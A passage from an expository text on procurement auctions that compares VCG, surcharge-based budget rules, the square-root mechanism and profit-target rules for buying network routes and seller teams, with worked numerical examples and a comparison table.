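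A buyer can achieve 1/k by adding a surcharge of B(1 − 1/k) to the total bid of each route with k links. It takes the route with the lowest result, or none if every result exceeds B, and pays each winner its threshold. Iwasaki and colleagues' protection against false names uses the same idea with a larger surcharge. A route with k links qualifies if it costs at most B/k. Each of its owners can then ask for at most B/k minus the route's cost on top of its own cost, so the total payment is at most

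c(P) + k(B/k − c(P)) = B − (k − 1)c(P),

which never exceeds B.

In Cai's example with a budget of 10, the three-link route carries a surcharge of 6.67. This raises its total from 3 to 9.67, which is less than the single link's 10. Each owner could ask for up to 0.33 more and still win, so the buyer pays 4 in all, compared with 24 under VCG. But if the single link cost 11 and the three links cost 1.2 each, the buyer would get nothing, although the route costs only 3.6.

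This rule caps the total payment but doesn't keep it low. Suppose the budget is 1,000 and the buyer can choose between a 100-link route that costs 5 in total and a single link that costs 100. The rule adds a surcharge of 990 to the long route, so the buyer takes the single link and pays 995, the most its owner could have asked for. Under the square-root mechanism, the buyer would take the long route and pay 505. The smaller surcharge also gives up the protection against false names. If a firm owns two links of a three-link route that costs nothing and the budget is 10, the firm can get 5 under one name but 6.67 under two.

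### When a frugal mechanism stays within the budget

VCG can also stay within a budget B if there is enough cheap competition. Suppose that no route has more than k links and that two routes with no link in common each cost at most B/k. Any winning link lies on at most one of these routes, so the other route avoids it and costs at most B/k. VCG never pays a winner more than the cost of the cheapest route that avoids it, so each winner receives at most B/k. There are at most k winners, so the total payment is at most B.

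The length limit has to apply to every route. If two single links cost 100 each and the budget is 100, both links meet the cost condition with k = 1. But if ten free links form a third route, VCG buys that route and pays each of its ten owners 100, or 1,000 in total. The buyer can prevent this by announcing before the auction that it will consider only routes with at most k links. This rule gives no one a reason to lie, because it depends on the map and not on the bids.

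The square-root mechanism has a similar condition. On a network with only two separate routes, of s₁ and s₂ links, it pays at most √(s₁s₂) times the cost of the more expensive route, so it is guaranteed to stay within the budget if both routes cost at most B/√(s₁s₂). With a budget of 1,000 and routes of 100 links and one link, that limit is 100 per route, compared with 10 under VCG.

On larger networks, let M be the largest value of √(*ab*) over all segments, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of links on the two sides. By Karlin and colleagues' bound, the buyer pays at most M times the total cost of the two routes it keeps. The payment is therefore at most B if two separate routes each cost at most B/(2M). When all routes have k links, M can be as large as k, and the condition is then twice as strict as the one for VCG.

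Because costs are private, a buyer can't check these conditions in advance and can only judge from past prices whether they are likely to hold. If it is wrong, it must pay more than its budget, because cancelling after seeing the payments would give sellers a reason to lie. With the surcharge, the buyer needs only one cheap route, and it risks ending up with no route rather than a large bill.

### Buyers who can choose how much to buy

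*Auctions for Structured Procurement* (Cary, Flaxman and colleagues, 2008) studies a buyer who can purchase several separate teams, or none, and wants to maximize profit after paying the sellers. In its example, five separate routes lead from s to t. One has six links that cost 1 each, and the other four are single links that cost 7, 7, 7 and 10. Each route is worth 14 to the buyer.

| Routes bought | Total VCG payment | Average payment per route | Buyer's profit |
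|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 19 | 9.50 | 9 |
| 3 | 26 | 8.67 | 16 |
| 4 | 60 | 15.00 | −4 |

If the buyer wants one route, VCG pays each of the six owners 2. The second and third routes cost the buyer 7 each, because another link at 7 is still available. A fourth route uses the last of these links, so the best remaining alternative costs 10. VCG then pays 5 to each of the six owners and 10 to each owner of a link that costs 7. Buying three routes is best, but the buyer doesn't know this before it sees the bids.

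A buyer could set a profit target, buy the largest number of teams that meets it under VCG payments, and buy nothing if no number meets it. Cary and colleagues prove that this rule is truthful if the feasible sets are the bases of a matroid, where sellers can replace one another one for one. For every other kind of job, they show that some seller gains by lying at certain costs.

In Cai's example, suppose the buyer values the route at 20 and wants only to avoid a loss. With honest bids, VCG would pay 24, so the buyer would cancel. But if one of the three owners bids 5 instead of 1, the other two receive 4 each, while the owner who lied still receives 8. The total falls to 16, so the purchase goes ahead and the owner who lied makes a profit of 7. In a matroid, a winner can't lower the other winners' payments this way, because each payment is the cost of the cheapest single replacement among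 the losers.

Other rules might still buy in exactly the cases where VCG could meet the target. Cary and colleagues found one for a pair of sellers competing with a single seller. The spending limit is the buyer's value minus its target profit. The buyer always takes the single seller and pays it the average of the pair's total cost and the spending limit. Suppose the limit is 20, the sellers in the pair cost 1 each, and the single seller costs 10. VCG would pay the pair 18, which meets the target, while this rule pays the single seller 11. The buyer saves 7, although the work costs 10 instead of 2.

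No such rule exists for two competing pairs. Suppose the limit is 60 and all four sellers cost 25, so each pair costs 50. VCG would pay 50, so the rule must buy one of the pairs. If one of the winners cut its bid from 25 to 5, VCG would pay 2 × 50 − 30 = 70, which is above the limit, so the rule must buy nothing. That seller would go from winning to losing by lowering its bid, which cannot happen in a truthful mechanism.

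For matroids, the buyer can also find a suitable target without prior knowledge. It splits the sellers at random into two halves, calculates the best profit VCG would leave it in each half, and uses that as the target for the other half, so no seller can influence its own target. Let n be the number of sellers in a team. If the best number of teams to buy is at least (8/ε²) log n, the buyer gets at least (1 − ε)/2 of the best VCG profit with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For teams of ten and ε = 1/2, the buyer gets at least a quarter of that profit at least 80 percent of the time, but this guarantee applies only if the best number of teams to buy is 74 or more.

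This is consistent with Eden and colleagues' result that a buyer who does not know the likely costs cannot be sure of any fraction of an informed buyer's profit. Cary and colleagues compare their buyer with one who pays VCG prices, not with an informed buyer. They note that this comparison would mean less for paths, where VCG may cost far more than the buyer wants to pay even for the ideal number of routes.

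### Which purchase suits which mechanism

The table compares the main options. The VCG and square-root mechanism columns cover buying a path when no seller has a monopoly, and the other two cover buying separate items whose values add up.

| | VCG | Square-root mechanism | Proportional share | Posted prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the buyer hires | The cheapest team | Sometimes a more expensive team with fewer members | The sellers with the lowest cost per unit of value, up to a cut-off | Sellers who accept their offers, until the money runs out |
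| Cap on the payment | None | None | The budget | The budget |
| Complete team | Always | Always | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Knowledge needed | The possible teams | The possible teams and their sizes | The value of each item | The value of each item and the likely cost of each seller |
| Worst-case guarantee | Pays at most the benchmark ν(c) times the number of winners | Frugality ratio within a factor of 2√2 of the best on every network | Half the best value if items are equal, a third if the buyer sometimes buys only the most valuable item | None for arbitrary costs; close to the best average value if each price is a small part of the budget |

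The choice between a frugal mechanism and a budget-feasible one depends mostly on whether part of the purchase is useful without the rest. Nine of ten datasets are usually worth almost as much as all ten, so a buyer of data can cap its spending and lose little. A buyer of a network route gets no value from nine of its ten links, so it has to accept either an uncertain bill or the risk of ending up without a route.

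The buyer can sometimes avoid this choice by asking general contractors to bid for the whole job. Each feasible set then has one member, and Vickrey's auction with a ceiling of B is enough. The winning contractor has to hire the subcontractors, but it may know their costs better than the buyer does.

Knowing that costs fall within a narrow range can also make a capped price safe. The two bid lists in Singer's proof are possible only if a member's cost could be either almost nothing or almost the whole budget. If a buyer knows that each of ten links costs between 8 and 10, it can offer 10 for each and always get the route for 100. If each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an offer of 0.9 to each owner would succeed only about 35 percent of the time, since all ten have to accept. The buyer would then pay 9 for a route whose average cost is 5, counting the cases where an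 owner refuses.

If the job has to be done at any price, VCG is enough when any winner can be replaced by a single losing bidder, as in a spanning tree or an order for identical units. Weighting the bids helps when a large team competes with a small one.

For separate items, the proportional share rule suits a buyer who has no other use for the money. A buyer who does have another use for it needs some prior idea of the sellers' costs to know when to stop buying, unless the market is large and the sellers are interchangeable. In that case, the buyer can use the bids of half the sellers to estimate the costs of the other half.
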